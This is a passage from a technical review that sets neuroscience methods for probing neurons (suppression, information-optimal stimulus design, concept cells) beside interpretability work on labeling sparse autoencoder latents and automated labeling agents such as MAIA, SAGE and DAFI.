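All of these experiments start from strong responses. Karantzas and colleagues also looked at the bottom of the response range in their digital-twin study of macaque V1 and V4, described earlier. A neuron can show suppression only if it is already active, so they measured each neuron's baseline, its firing rate while the monkey looked at a gray screen just before the images.

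They then computed the skewness of the twin's predicted responses to photographs. Skewness is near zero when responses spread evenly to both sides of the mean and high when a few images produce much larger responses than the rest. It varied continuously across neurons. Neurons with higher baselines tended to have lower skewness, and their responses to photographs fell both above and below the baseline. Karantzas and colleagues called neurons with a skewness below 2 "non-sparse", a cutoff they chose for convenience. In V4, 168 of the 205 well-predicted neurons were non-sparse.

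For each non-sparse neuron, they used the usual gradient search to build a most exciting and a least exciting image. They also picked the photographs with the highest and lowest predicted responses. All the images had the same overall contrast within the receptive field, so the least exciting image could not be a blank patch.

The least exciting images had as much structure as the most exciting ones. In V1, they differed from the preferred pattern in orientation, stripe width, position and texture, often in several at once. In V4, they showed particular contours, colors and textures. As a control, the team simulated standard models of V1 simple and complex cells. The simple cell's least exciting images were shifted versions of its preferred stripes, and the complex cell's had nothing in common. Neither model explains the least exciting images found for real neurons.

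Karantzas and colleagues checked the predictions against recorded responses to images left out of training. The test image with the lowest predicted response tended to bring firing below the baseline in non-sparse neurons. The prediction was no better than chance for sparse neurons, since nearly all their weak responses were close to the baseline. The evidence for the synthesized images is less direct, because the researchers did not test them in the animals, although separately trained models also predicted very low responses to them.

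A neuron's response to an image might depend on how much that image resembles one that excites the neuron and one that suppresses it. For V4, the team scored 200,000 images by their similarity to the neuron's best and worst images, then fitted a linear model to predict the twin's responses from the two scores. The scores explained 23% of the variance for non-sparse neurons and 13% for sparse ones, compared with 4% and 2% when random images replaced the best and worst. Replacing only the worst image made the fit worse for non-sparse neurons but hardly changed it for sparse ones. For non-sparse neurons, the suppressive image therefore helps predict responses in the middle of the range, although 77% of the variance remains unexplained.

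An image that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another, even one in a different monkey. The same general pattern appeared in recordings from eight mice, which covered 598 neurons in V1 and 476 in two neighboring visual areas.

A reviewer for *eLife* objected that the twins had failed for about half of the V4 neurons, that equal pixel contrast might not mean equal contrast for a nonlinear cell, and that earlier studies had already found suppression by particular natural images. Karantzas and colleagues replied that their conclusions covered only the well-predicted neurons. They also softened the claim about contrast and cited the earlier work. They have not measured how a neuron's exciting and suppressing features relate to each other.

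#### Anti-preferred stimuli

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from their own V4 recordings in *A Tale of Two Tails*. They describe neurons whose response distributions have two tails, one for preferred images and one for anti-preferred images, which produce the weakest responses. The median skewness was 0.87 for 219 V4 neurons, compared with 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50 after the ReLU.

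Gondur and colleagues tested the suppression directly. From 500,000 photographs, they used models of the neurons to choose about ten preferred and ten anti-preferred ones for each neuron, then showed them to the monkeys in a later session. For a typical neuron, only 5.5% of randomly chosen photographs produced a weaker response than the anti-preferred ones. The anti-preferred photographs also produced a weaker response than a blank gray screen, so a lack of features alone does not explain their effect. Natural anti-preferred images suppressed the neurons more than synthesized ones did, which is a reason for caution about the least exciting images that Karantzas and colleagues built with gradients.

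Next, they tested how well responses in the middle of the range can be predicted from the extremes. They trained small networks to imitate the V4 models from a limited number of images, then evaluated these networks on random photographs. With fewer than 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than a random selection, while preferred images alone worked worse. Images from the middle of the range also worked poorly on their own, probably because they all produce about the same response and so contain little information about what changes it.

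People showed a similar pattern when they had to guess which of two photographs would activate a V4 model more. They did best after seeing both preferred and anti-preferred images, and about as well after seeing only preferred images as after seeing none. For ResNet50 units, however, adding anti-preferred images did not improve their guesses.

The anti-preferred images still helped the small networks imitate ResNet50 units, including units that were silent on most images. Gondur and colleagues explain this with the example of a dog detector. A network trained only on photographs of dogs may learn which breeds activate the unit most, but not that the unit doesn't respond to cats and airplanes.

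### Suppression in SAE latents

An SAE latent has no raised baseline. Texts that give pre-ReLU values of −0.1 and −8 both leave the latent at zero. A latent that is on at a fixed strength for one token in 1,000 and off otherwise has a skewness of about 32, far above the cutoff of 2 for the neurons.

As with random prompts, the experimenter can record p instead. The texts that give its lowest values may have something in common, but it would be risky to treat that pattern as the latent's anti-preferred stimulus. When p is well below zero, changing it slightly affects neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty, so training does nothing to make its exact value meaningful. The decoder also never receives these negative values, whereas a drop in a V4 neuron's firing can affect the cells it connects to.

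If the model represents something opposed to the latent's feature, another latent may have to represent it. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of positive and negative sentiment, which a model could store as opposite ends of a single direction. Latents that can't be negative must either split that direction in two or lose one end. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that splitting uses twice as many latents for every such direction. Both papers propose latents that can take either sign. With an ordinary SAE, an experimenter could look for a second latent whose decoder direction is nearly opposite to that of the first.

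That search would miss suppression by an unrelated feature, which may be common in V4. Gondur and colleagues found that a neuron's preferred features barely predicted its anti-preferred ones. Physiologists also reveal suppression by adding a second stimulus to the preferred one. In V1, for instance, adding stripes at right angles to the preferred ones reduces a cell's response. The equivalent for text is to add words to a passage that activates the latent.

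*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that stop activating when a prompt becomes more specific. Automatic labels for these lost latents tended to score slightly lower than labels for latents that stayed active. The difference was weak, and the paper warns against concluding that the lost latents matter less to the model. Recording p before and after the change would show whether a latent fell just below its threshold or far below it.

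### Weak and middling activations

If a latent is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus, its top ten examples cover 0.1% of those tokens. The rest may look quite different, as they do for the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that plotting only the top samples also creates a false gap where a long tail of small activations would be. For one latent in that study, which responds to possessive pronouns, 99% of 128,000 sampled activations were below 0.00002.

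One way to check the middle of the response range is to test each part of the range separately. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an "intruder" task to do this for latents in a small language model. A judge sees several passages that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. In each trial, the activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution, which gives a separate accuracy for each tenth. If the judge does well on the top tenth but no better than chance on the fifth, a label based on top examples applies only to strong activations.

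*From What to How* (2025) studied SAE components in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the clearest components tended to have the largest top activations. Comparisons like this between components may help a researcher choose which ones to study, but they don't show whether a given component means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active.

### Similar texts that a latent misses

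Top examples also can't show which texts a latent fails to respond to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a latent that seems to detect harmful requests. If it responds to only some of them, studying it won't reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general. They measured sensitivity, the share of relevant texts that do activate the latent, in four steps:

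1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the latent. Ten are its top examples, and the other five come from the rest of its range, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts like them.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Score the latent by the fraction of new texts that activate it.

The writing model receives no verbal label. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the labels were too general.

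Tian and colleagues tested SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. In a separate test, sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE they compared. Wider SAEs therefore contain more latents that respond to only part of what they seem to represent.

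One known cause is feature absorption. When an SAE has one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty can favor using only the algebra latent on algebra texts. The mathematics latent then does not activate on those texts, although every example that does activate it is about mathematics.

A latent with a clear label can still have low sensitivity. In one SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, so chance could explain some of the low sensitivity scores, but not many. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would respond to half or fewer.

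To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the original examples without knowing which were which. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. But some failures do seem to come from the method. Eight latents with clear labels scored zero, three of them possibly because the new texts began with the key word, leaving no context before it.

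The averages probably overstate the dictionaries' sensitivity. The study excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when their own examples were shortened. These exclusions removed 51% of the sampled latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. In the separate test of smaller SAEs, excluding latents that failed on their own shortened examples raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Part of that rise is justified, because a latent that needs a long context can't respond to a short text. Sensitivity still declined with width when the team changed the cutoff or adjusted for how often latents were active.

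### Selectivity, sensitivity and invariance in one latent

Suppose a latent has the label "doses of medicine", and a researcher checks it on 10,000 passages, of which 200 mention a dose.

| Passages | Number | Latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Dose in figures, such as "500 mg" | 125 | 115 |
| Dose in words, such as "five hundred milligrams" | 75 | 5 |
| No dose | 9,800 | 30 |

Selectivity here means the share of passages activating the latent that have the property. The latent is active on 150 passages, and 120 of them mention a dose, so its selectivity is 80%. It is active on 120 of the 200 passages that mention a dose, so its sensitivity is 60%.

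Selectivity depends on how common the property is. If only 20 of the 10,000 passages mentioned a dose and the latent behaved the same way, it would be active on about 12 of those and 31 others. Its selectivity would fall to about 28%, while its sensitivity would stay the same.

To measure invariance, the researcher has to change passages and compare the latent's activation before and after. Suppose they take 100 passages in which the latent responds to a dose written in figures. Replacing the drug's name leaves the activation within 10% of its original value in 95 passages, but writing the dose in words does so in only 4. The latent is therefore largely invariant to the drug but not to the way the dose is written.

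A better label would be "doses written in figures", which raises sensitivity to 115 out of 125, or 92%, and lowers selectivity slightly, to 115 out of 150, or 77%. The method of Tian and colleagues would probably give a score close to the higher sensitivity, because a language model that saw only examples written in figures would write new ones the same way. The method can therefore give a high score even when the label is much too broad.

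## Choosing stimuli that test a hypothesis

A label such as "doses of medicine" is a guess about a unit's response function, and some inputs test that guess much better than others. Text that strongly activates the unit is often a poor test, because rival labels usually come from the same top examples and so all predict a strong response to similar text. An experimenter can use the results so far to choose the stimulus from which they will learn the most about the unit, rather than looking for the strongest response.

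The two aims can conflict. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, points out that maximizing a cell's firing rate often minimizes what the experimenter can expect to learn. A neuron with a single filter k shows why. Suppose the experimenter knows the filter's length but not its direction, and k and every stimulus x have length one. Let t = k·x, the cosine of the angle between them, and let g(t) be the neuron's mean spike count, with Poisson noise. The information that one response gives about the direction of k is then proportional to

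$$\frac{g'(t)^2\,(1-t^2)}{g(t)}$$

This expression is zero for the preferred stimulus (t = 1), because the response is at its peak there and rotating the filter slightly hardly changes it. If g(t) = e³ᵗ, the expression is largest at t = 0.72. The most informative stimulus is therefore about 44 degrees away from the filter, and the neuron responds to it at only 43% of its maximum rate.

### Expected information gain

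The same idea works for any set of hypotheses that make predictions. Let p(θ) be the probability that hypothesis θ is correct, given the data so far. The experimenter's uncertainty, in bits, is the entropy

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

The expected information gain of a stimulus x is the average amount by which the response r will reduce this uncertainty:

$$I(x) = H(\theta) - E_r\big[H(\theta \mid r, x)\big] = H(r \mid x) - \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,H(r \mid x, \theta)$$

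The second form is usually easier to calculate. It is the uncertainty about the response minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the experimenter knew which hypothesis was correct. The result is high when each hypothesis makes a firm prediction and the predictions differ.

Suppose a latent is active on "1066", "1815" and "1969". Hypothesis A is that it responds to years, and hypothesis B is that it responds to any four-digit number. Each has a probability of 0.5.

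| Prompt | Chance of a response under A | Chance under B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1994" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| "PIN 4821" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.62 bits |

For "PIN 4821", the overall chance of a response is 0.475, so the response has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The remaining entropy is 0.286 bits if A is correct and 0.469 bits if B is correct, an average of 0.378 bits. The gain is therefore 0.998 − 0.378 = 0.62 bits. If the latent responds, the probability of B rises to 95%. If it does not, the probability of A rises to 90%. "In 1994" leaves both probabilities at 50% whether or not the latent responds, even though it is probably the better prompt for activating the latent.

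A latent's responses have no noise, so these probabilities allow for labels that are roughly right but have exceptions. The experimenter would therefore learn nothing from running "PIN 4821" a second time and would need a new prompt, such as "Room 6150".

The calculation also covers only the hypotheses the experimenter has thought of. The latent might respond to any number beginning with 10, 18 or 19, whether or not it is a year. It would then not respond to "PIN 4821", and the experimenter would wrongly favor A. Testing "PIN 1994" would have distinguished this hypothesis from A.

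A yes-or-no response can provide at most one bit. In Paninski's example of a detection threshold, a person always sees a light above a certain brightness and never below it. Ten well-chosen tests then narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the original range. More generally, he proved that always choosing the most informative stimulus is, over many trials, never less efficient than drawing stimuli at random from a fixed distribution. The proof requires that the correct model be among the candidates and that some stimulus can distinguish it from each of the others.

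### Estimating a filter during the experiment

In a real experiment, a computer has to choose the next stimulus before the animal is ready for it. Lewi, Butera and Paninski, in *Real-time adaptive information-theoretic optimization of neurophysiology experiments*, made this fast enough for neurons with one filter. Their model has an expected spike count of exp(k·x), with optional terms for recent spikes. They represent the experimenter's knowledge of k as a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ is the current estimate and whose covariance matrix C describes the uncertainty in every direction. Each trial has three steps:

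1. Show the stimulus x and count the spikes.
2. Update the Gaussian. The mean moves toward a filter that better explains the count, and the covariance shrinks according to

$$C_{\text{new}}^{-1} = C^{-1} + e^{\mu_{\text{new}}\cdot x}\,x x^{T}$$

3. Choose the next stimulus, within a limit on total power, to maximize

$$F(x) = e^{\mu\cdot x + \frac{1}{2}x^{T}Cx}\;\;x^{T}Cx$$

The first factor in F is the expected spike count, and the second is the uncertainty about k·x. The best stimulus therefore probes a direction in which the filter is still poorly known, while producing enough spikes to be informative. Without the power limit there would be no best stimulus, because more contrast would always provide more information.

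For example, suppose the current estimate is μ = (1, 0), with a variance of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and every stimulus has length one. A stimulus along the current estimate scores 0.29, and one along the more uncertain second axis scores 0.64. The best stimulus is about 64 degrees from the current estimate and scores 0.81.

Lewi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated V1 cell with a striped filter of 25 × 33 pixels. The estimate approached the true filter about ten times as fast as with random stimuli. They approximated the distribution as Gaussian, which reduced the choice of stimulus to a search over a single number. This search took about 15 milliseconds for a filter with 100 weights. The method can also follow a neuron whose filter drifts, because the computer adds a little uncertainty to C after each trial, giving older responses less weight.

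All of these tests used simulated neurons. In a 2013 review, DiMattina and Zhang describe a later study by the same group on auditory neurons in birds, in which adaptively chosen songs gave accurate estimates from far fewer samples. But as of that review, nobody had run the procedure during a recording.

For models with several layers, the choice of stimuli can determine whether the experimenter can identify the parameters. Suppose a hidden neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w and applies a function that behaves like squaring for weak inputs but levels off for strong ones, and a second weight v scales the output. For weak inputs, the response is v(wx)². The pairs v = 1, w = 2 and v = 4, w = 1 then give identical responses, so no amount of data from weak inputs could distinguish them. Inputs strong enough to reach the level part of the curve would distinguish them. DiMattina and Zhang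 simulated a network in which adaptively chosen stimuli removed this kind of ambiguity but random stimuli did not.

### Estimating two models, then making them disagree

DiMattina and Zhang recommend two stages when the experimenter doesn't know which kind of model is right. In the first, the experimenter fits each candidate model, showing the most useful stimulus for each in turn. In the second, they show stimuli on which the fitted models disagree. For two models with Gaussian noise, the best choice is

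$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[f_1(x) - f_2(x)\big]^2$$

The two "pediatrics" units described earlier have responses of ab and (a + b)/2, where a measures how far a passage concerns medicine and b how far it concerns children. The squared difference between their responses is zero on the passage that both units respond to most strongly. It is largest, at 0.25, on a passage with only one of the two properties, such as one about heart surgery in adults.

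The first stage is necessary because badly fitted parameters can make two models' predictions differ for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses being tested. But it may not be enough to show which model is right. In a simulation, DiMattina and Zhang compared a model that added the outputs of two filters with one that multiplied them, using data from a simulated neuron that added. After the first stage, a standard statistical criterion picked the correct model about half the time. After another 500 stimuli chosen to separate the models, it picked the correct one in 24 of 25 runs. Using 500 random stimuli instead gave no improvement, and using 500 chosen for fitting the models gave only a moderate one. Researchers have since used the method to compare two models of neurons in the primate auditory midbrain.

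### Explaining, simulating and scoring

Researchers who label artificial units usually state their hypotheses in words instead of equations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the writing and testing of such hypotheses in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to. A simulator, also a language model, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

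This is the early attempt, mentioned at the start, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. It produced few high scores. OpenAI noted that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Feldhus and Kopf add that the score depends on the simulator, a second opaque model, so it can be hard to tell whether a high score is due to the explanation or the simulator.

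A high score may also fail to show which of two labels is correct. Suppose a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 100 four-digit numbers, 95 of them years, and a latent responds only to the years. With a perfect simulator, the correct label, "years", would give a correlation of 1, but the wrong label, "four-digit numbers", would still give 0.97. The difference is small because the labels disagree only on the five numbers that aren't years.

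*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 labels more strictly by checking whether a neuron was active on all text that referred to the stated concept and on no other text. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates.

The OpenAI team had already improved the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanation, running these through the model and having GPT-4 revise the explanation. Later systems use this kind of experiment as their main method.

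### Agents that design experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the best-known of these systems, to study vision networks. MAIA equips GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, with a set of tools. The agent typically begins with the 15 photographs that most activate a unit, suggests what they have in common, and writes short programs to test the idea. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, it can generate or edit images to put one on a pet and another on a child. It can also ask another copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier results, to describe the images. This is meant to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read new results as support for an existing idea.

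Rott Shaham and colleagues scored three labels for each unit against one another. One came from MAIA, one from human experts and one from MILAN, an older system that labels top examples in one pass. A language model used each label to write seven image prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not. For each label, another language model then picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely, and the researchers measured the unit's responses to the resulting images. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but a label mentions only trains, the model may put a prompt about dogs among the seven least likely, and the unit's strong response will count against the label. But this works only if one of the other labels mentions dogs.

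MAIA's labels scored higher than MILAN's for all three networks tested and were often about as good as the experts'. The researchers also built 85 artificial test units whose correct labels they knew. Human judges preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to an expert's in 53%, which is close to an even split.

Another test gave MAIA a version of the French recipe problem. A network had learned to recognize four dog breeds from photographs in which each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background. MAIA experimented on 50 units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dogs. A classifier that used only these units was right on 83.7% of test images with different backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 77.9% for a classifier that used all 50 units. MAIA never saw a set of photographs in which breed and background were independent,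 so it probably identified the dog units by testing them on images it made itself.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the system still suffered from confirmation bias and sometimes drew conclusions from too few images, so it needed human supervision. Its image tools also made mistakes: when the agent requested a flagpole without a flag, the picture might still include a flag. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that adds a stage in which the agent tests its first conclusion again. In one case, the agent first concluded that a network associated teddy bears with educational settings, but the second round of tests showed that images of children interacting directly with the bear scored highest.

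Cost is another limit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 to label 100 units of one vision network with MAIA and $116 for 100 units of another. In each set, 10 to 20 units needed a second run because the first produced no label. At 65 cents each, labeling a dictionary of 34 million latents would cost about $22 million. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids this expense by first selecting the few latents a task needs and using MAIA only on those.

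#### Testing the latents of language models

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to SAE latents. An agent reads the ten examples that activate a latent most and writes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the latent if the explanation is right, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. It can accept more than one if the latent responds to several things.

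Han and colleagues tested 120 latents from three models, comparing the agent's labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents. They measured how often text written from a label activated the latent. For one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 12% with Neuronpedia's labels and 67% with the agent's. The agent's labels also predicted activations on existing text better, but the gains were smaller, and there was none in one layer.

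One latent that Neuronpedia labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'" in fact responded to the ending of "can't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", and neither activated it. These prompts were good tests because the broad label predicted a response and the narrower explanation didn't. But SAGE doesn't deliberately look for such prompts. It writes each text to confirm one explanation, and the same text may fit the other three equally well.

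The measure of success also favors labels that are too narrow. If a latent responds to all years but is labeled "the year 1994", text written from the label will activate it every time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, correct for this by also scoring prompts that should not activate the latent. Given a label, a language model writes one set of texts that fit it and a second set of "boundary" texts that are close in meaning but fall just outside it. If A is the share of the first set that activates the latent and B is the share of the second set that doesn't, the score is

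$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A label that is too broad lowers A, because some of the texts that fit it will not activate the latent. A label that is too narrow lowers B. For example, if the year latent were labeled "the year 1994", a boundary text such as "in 1995" would activate it despite not fitting the label. If A is 1 and B is 0.2, the score is only 0.33.

Their agent, DAFI, uses this score to revise its labels for up to ten rounds. On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%, but the comparison favors DAFI because SAGE does not revise its labels to improve this particular score. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 94.0% on 25 latents without a spending limit, but used 13.3 million tokens per latent, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million. Even at DAFI's rate, labeling a dictionary of 16,384 latents would take more than 12 billion tokens.

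DAFI can also work without corpus examples, by inserting every token in the vocabulary into a short template and checking which ones activate the latent. Labels that started from this evidence eventually scored 88.5%, only slightly below those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. This suggests that many of the latents depend mainly on single tokens, or at least that single tokens give the agent enough to start from.

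*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task. An agent receives a description of a concept and has to find the latent that best represents it. It can submit up to 64 texts at a time, see which latents they activate, and write better texts before making its choice. The benchmark then tests the chosen latent on a separate set of inputs.

#### Which methods separate rival labels?

| Method | How it chooses test inputs | Does it aim to separate rival labels? |
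|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Existing text, plus counterexamples during revision | Only during revision |
| MAIA | The agent designs images to test its ideas | Sometimes, at the agent's discretion |
| SAGE | Text that should confirm one explanation | No |
| DAFI | Text just inside and just outside one label | Partly |

None of the three agents in the table calculates which input has the highest expected information gain. This matters less for artificial units than for neurons, because running 50 prompts through a model takes very little compute, so a researcher can run them all instead of choosing the best one. But all 50 may be useless if they all resemble "In 1994". The calculation is therefore most helpful for deciding what kind of prompt to write, especially when a corpus contains few examples on which the labels disagree.

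Two other studies deliberately look for such examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that closely resemble a latent's activating examples but don't activate it. Random sentences are too easy a test. If a latent responds only to doses but is labeled "medicine", the label will correctly predict that a sentence about football won't activate it, but wrongly predict that a sentence about a hospital will.

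Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, compare two explanations for why a latent is active on step-by-step solutions. It might respond to the reasoning, or only to words that often accompany it, such as "therefore". Because the two usually occur together in ordinary text, the researchers inserted such tokens into other text and had a language model search for counterexamples. In the conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, they conclude that SAEs can favor simple patterns that occur alongside reasoning. Of the language-model studies here, this one comes closest to the second stage of DiMattina and Zhang's procedure.

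### Describing neurons in the monkey's visual cortex

In May 2026, Lad, Franke and colleagues, including Rott Shaham, applied automated labeling to biological neurons in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They used digital twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4 to test whether a short description in words contains enough information to produce new images that strongly excite or suppress a neuron.

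For each neuron, the twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs, and the researchers took the 15 with the highest predictions. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each of these, then condensed the captions into a description of what excited the neuron. For neurons with a raised baseline, it wrote a second description based on the 15 photographs with the lowest predictions. The researchers used captions because such models are better at comparing many texts than many images.

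To test a description, the researchers used Gemini to turn it into several prompts and an image generator, Imagen 4.0, to produce a picture from each. The descriptions often did not specify a pattern's exact position or angle, so the researchers shifted, rotated and resized each picture to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen photographs. The table shows the share of neurons for which the best picture reached each target, relative to the neuron's predicted responses to natural photographs.

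| Area and type of description | Neurons | Target | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activating | 205 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activating | 205 | Above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | Below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, activating | 438 | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
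| V1, activating | 438 | Above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | Below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The difference between the last two columns is strong evidence that the descriptions contain information about the modeled neurons, since both sets of pictures went through the same adjustments. Many V4 descriptions combined shape, color and texture, as in a round, glossy, eye-like form with a bright highlight. The V1 descriptions mostly concerned edge angle, stripe width and contrast.

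Lad and colleagues regard the V1 descriptions as a check on the method, because the method recovered well-known properties without any built-in knowledge of neuroscience. The check is weaker than that suggests, because they asked Gemini about orientation and size in their instructions, and its training data almost certainly included material about V1.

Suppression in V1 was much harder to describe. One possible reason is that many different patterns suppress the same neuron, so a single description can't cover them. Another is that words and image generators are poor at specifying exact angles and stripe widths. That problem should also affect descriptions of what activates a neuron, but those worked as well in V1 as in V4. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

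The targets are also fairly easy to reach. For each neuron, about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs produce responses above the 95th percentile, and a description passes if its single best picture does too. Lad and colleagues did not check whether the pictures produced responses as strong as the 15 photographs behind the description. The test also doesn't penalize a description for being too narrow. If a neuron responds to any round, dark object, a description of eyes could still pass. Boundary pictures, like DAFI's boundary texts, would help reveal this.

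Most importantly, every response came from a digital twin, and nobody has shown the pictures to the monkeys. As in the earlier study by Karantzas and colleagues, the analysis left out neurons that the twins predicted poorly, including about half of those in V4. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin were also trained on photographs like those in ImageNet, the source of the 1.2 million images, so their outputs may be consistent with each other on images where the real neuron would respond differently. This consistency could explain part of the results, but the random photographs show that it can't explain all of them.

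Gemini wrote each description once and did not revise it after the test. Lad and colleagues suggest that an agent like MAIA could run many rounds of experiments on the twin and give experimenters its most confident predictions to test in the animal. Recording time would be better used on pictures for which two plausible descriptions predict different responses, because a picture that should excite the neuron under every description would mostly test the twin.

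## Single units or populations

Describing what excites a single neuron is useful only if the single neuron is a sensible unit to study. Many neuroscientists now think that the brain represents most things in the joint activity of many neurons, and that any one neuron's tuning can be close to arbitrary. If they are right, a single unit's preferred stimulus may not correspond to anything the brain or network represents.

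### The neuron doctrine

The best-known case for single units comes from the physiologist Horace Barlow. Barlow (1972), in *Single Units and Sensation*, reduced it to five claims, which he called speculative dogmas:

1. To understand the nervous system, we need to look at how cells interact, and not at anything larger or smaller.
2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
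3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in what the animal senses.
4. A perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a great many, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
5. Rapid firing in such a neuron means that its trigger feature is almost certainly present.

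If the last two claims are true, finding a high-level neuron's preferred stimulus comes close to finding its meaning. Neither claim requires a "grandmother cell" (Lettvin's 1969 term for a neuron that stands for one particular person), because several of Barlow's neurons could be active together, like words in a sentence.

More than thirty years later, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, found neurons that fit the fourth claim surprisingly well. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Soon afterward, the team showed three to eight different pictures of each one whose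 picture had drawn a response.

The recordings covered 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were mixed signals from neighboring cells. Only 132 units responded to at least one picture, and those responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures. One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Overall, 51 units responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject.

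Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which a neuron must respond to exactly one picture and to the written name of what the picture shows. Of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to the written name.

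Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that eight of their 51 invariant units responded to two different subjects, and they did not conclude that each neuron stands for one thing. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a similar case, a neuron that fired to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

They also pointed out that if each neuron had only one effective subject, a short session would rarely find it. If a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, a set of 94 pictures would include a given neuron's subject about 0.9% of the time, yet 64 of the 343 single neurons (19%) responded to at least one. For that, each neuron would have to respond to about 22 of the 10,000 subjects. This estimate is rough, since 10,000 is a guess and the team chose some pictures after interviewing the patient. But "Jennifer Aniston"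 is probably an incomplete label for that neuron.

In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) wrote that his original theory of redundancy reduction in sensory systems had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons. This revision does little to weaken the case for single units, because the second dogma concerns the number of neurons active at a time, which can be small even if the brain uses a huge number overall.

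### Codes spread over many neurons

In the motor cortex, a single neuron clearly isn't enough. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to press a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The eight directions were spread roughly evenly through three-dimensional space. Of 282 cells related to arm movement, 224 had firing rates that fit a cosine:

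$$d(M) = b + k\cos\theta$$

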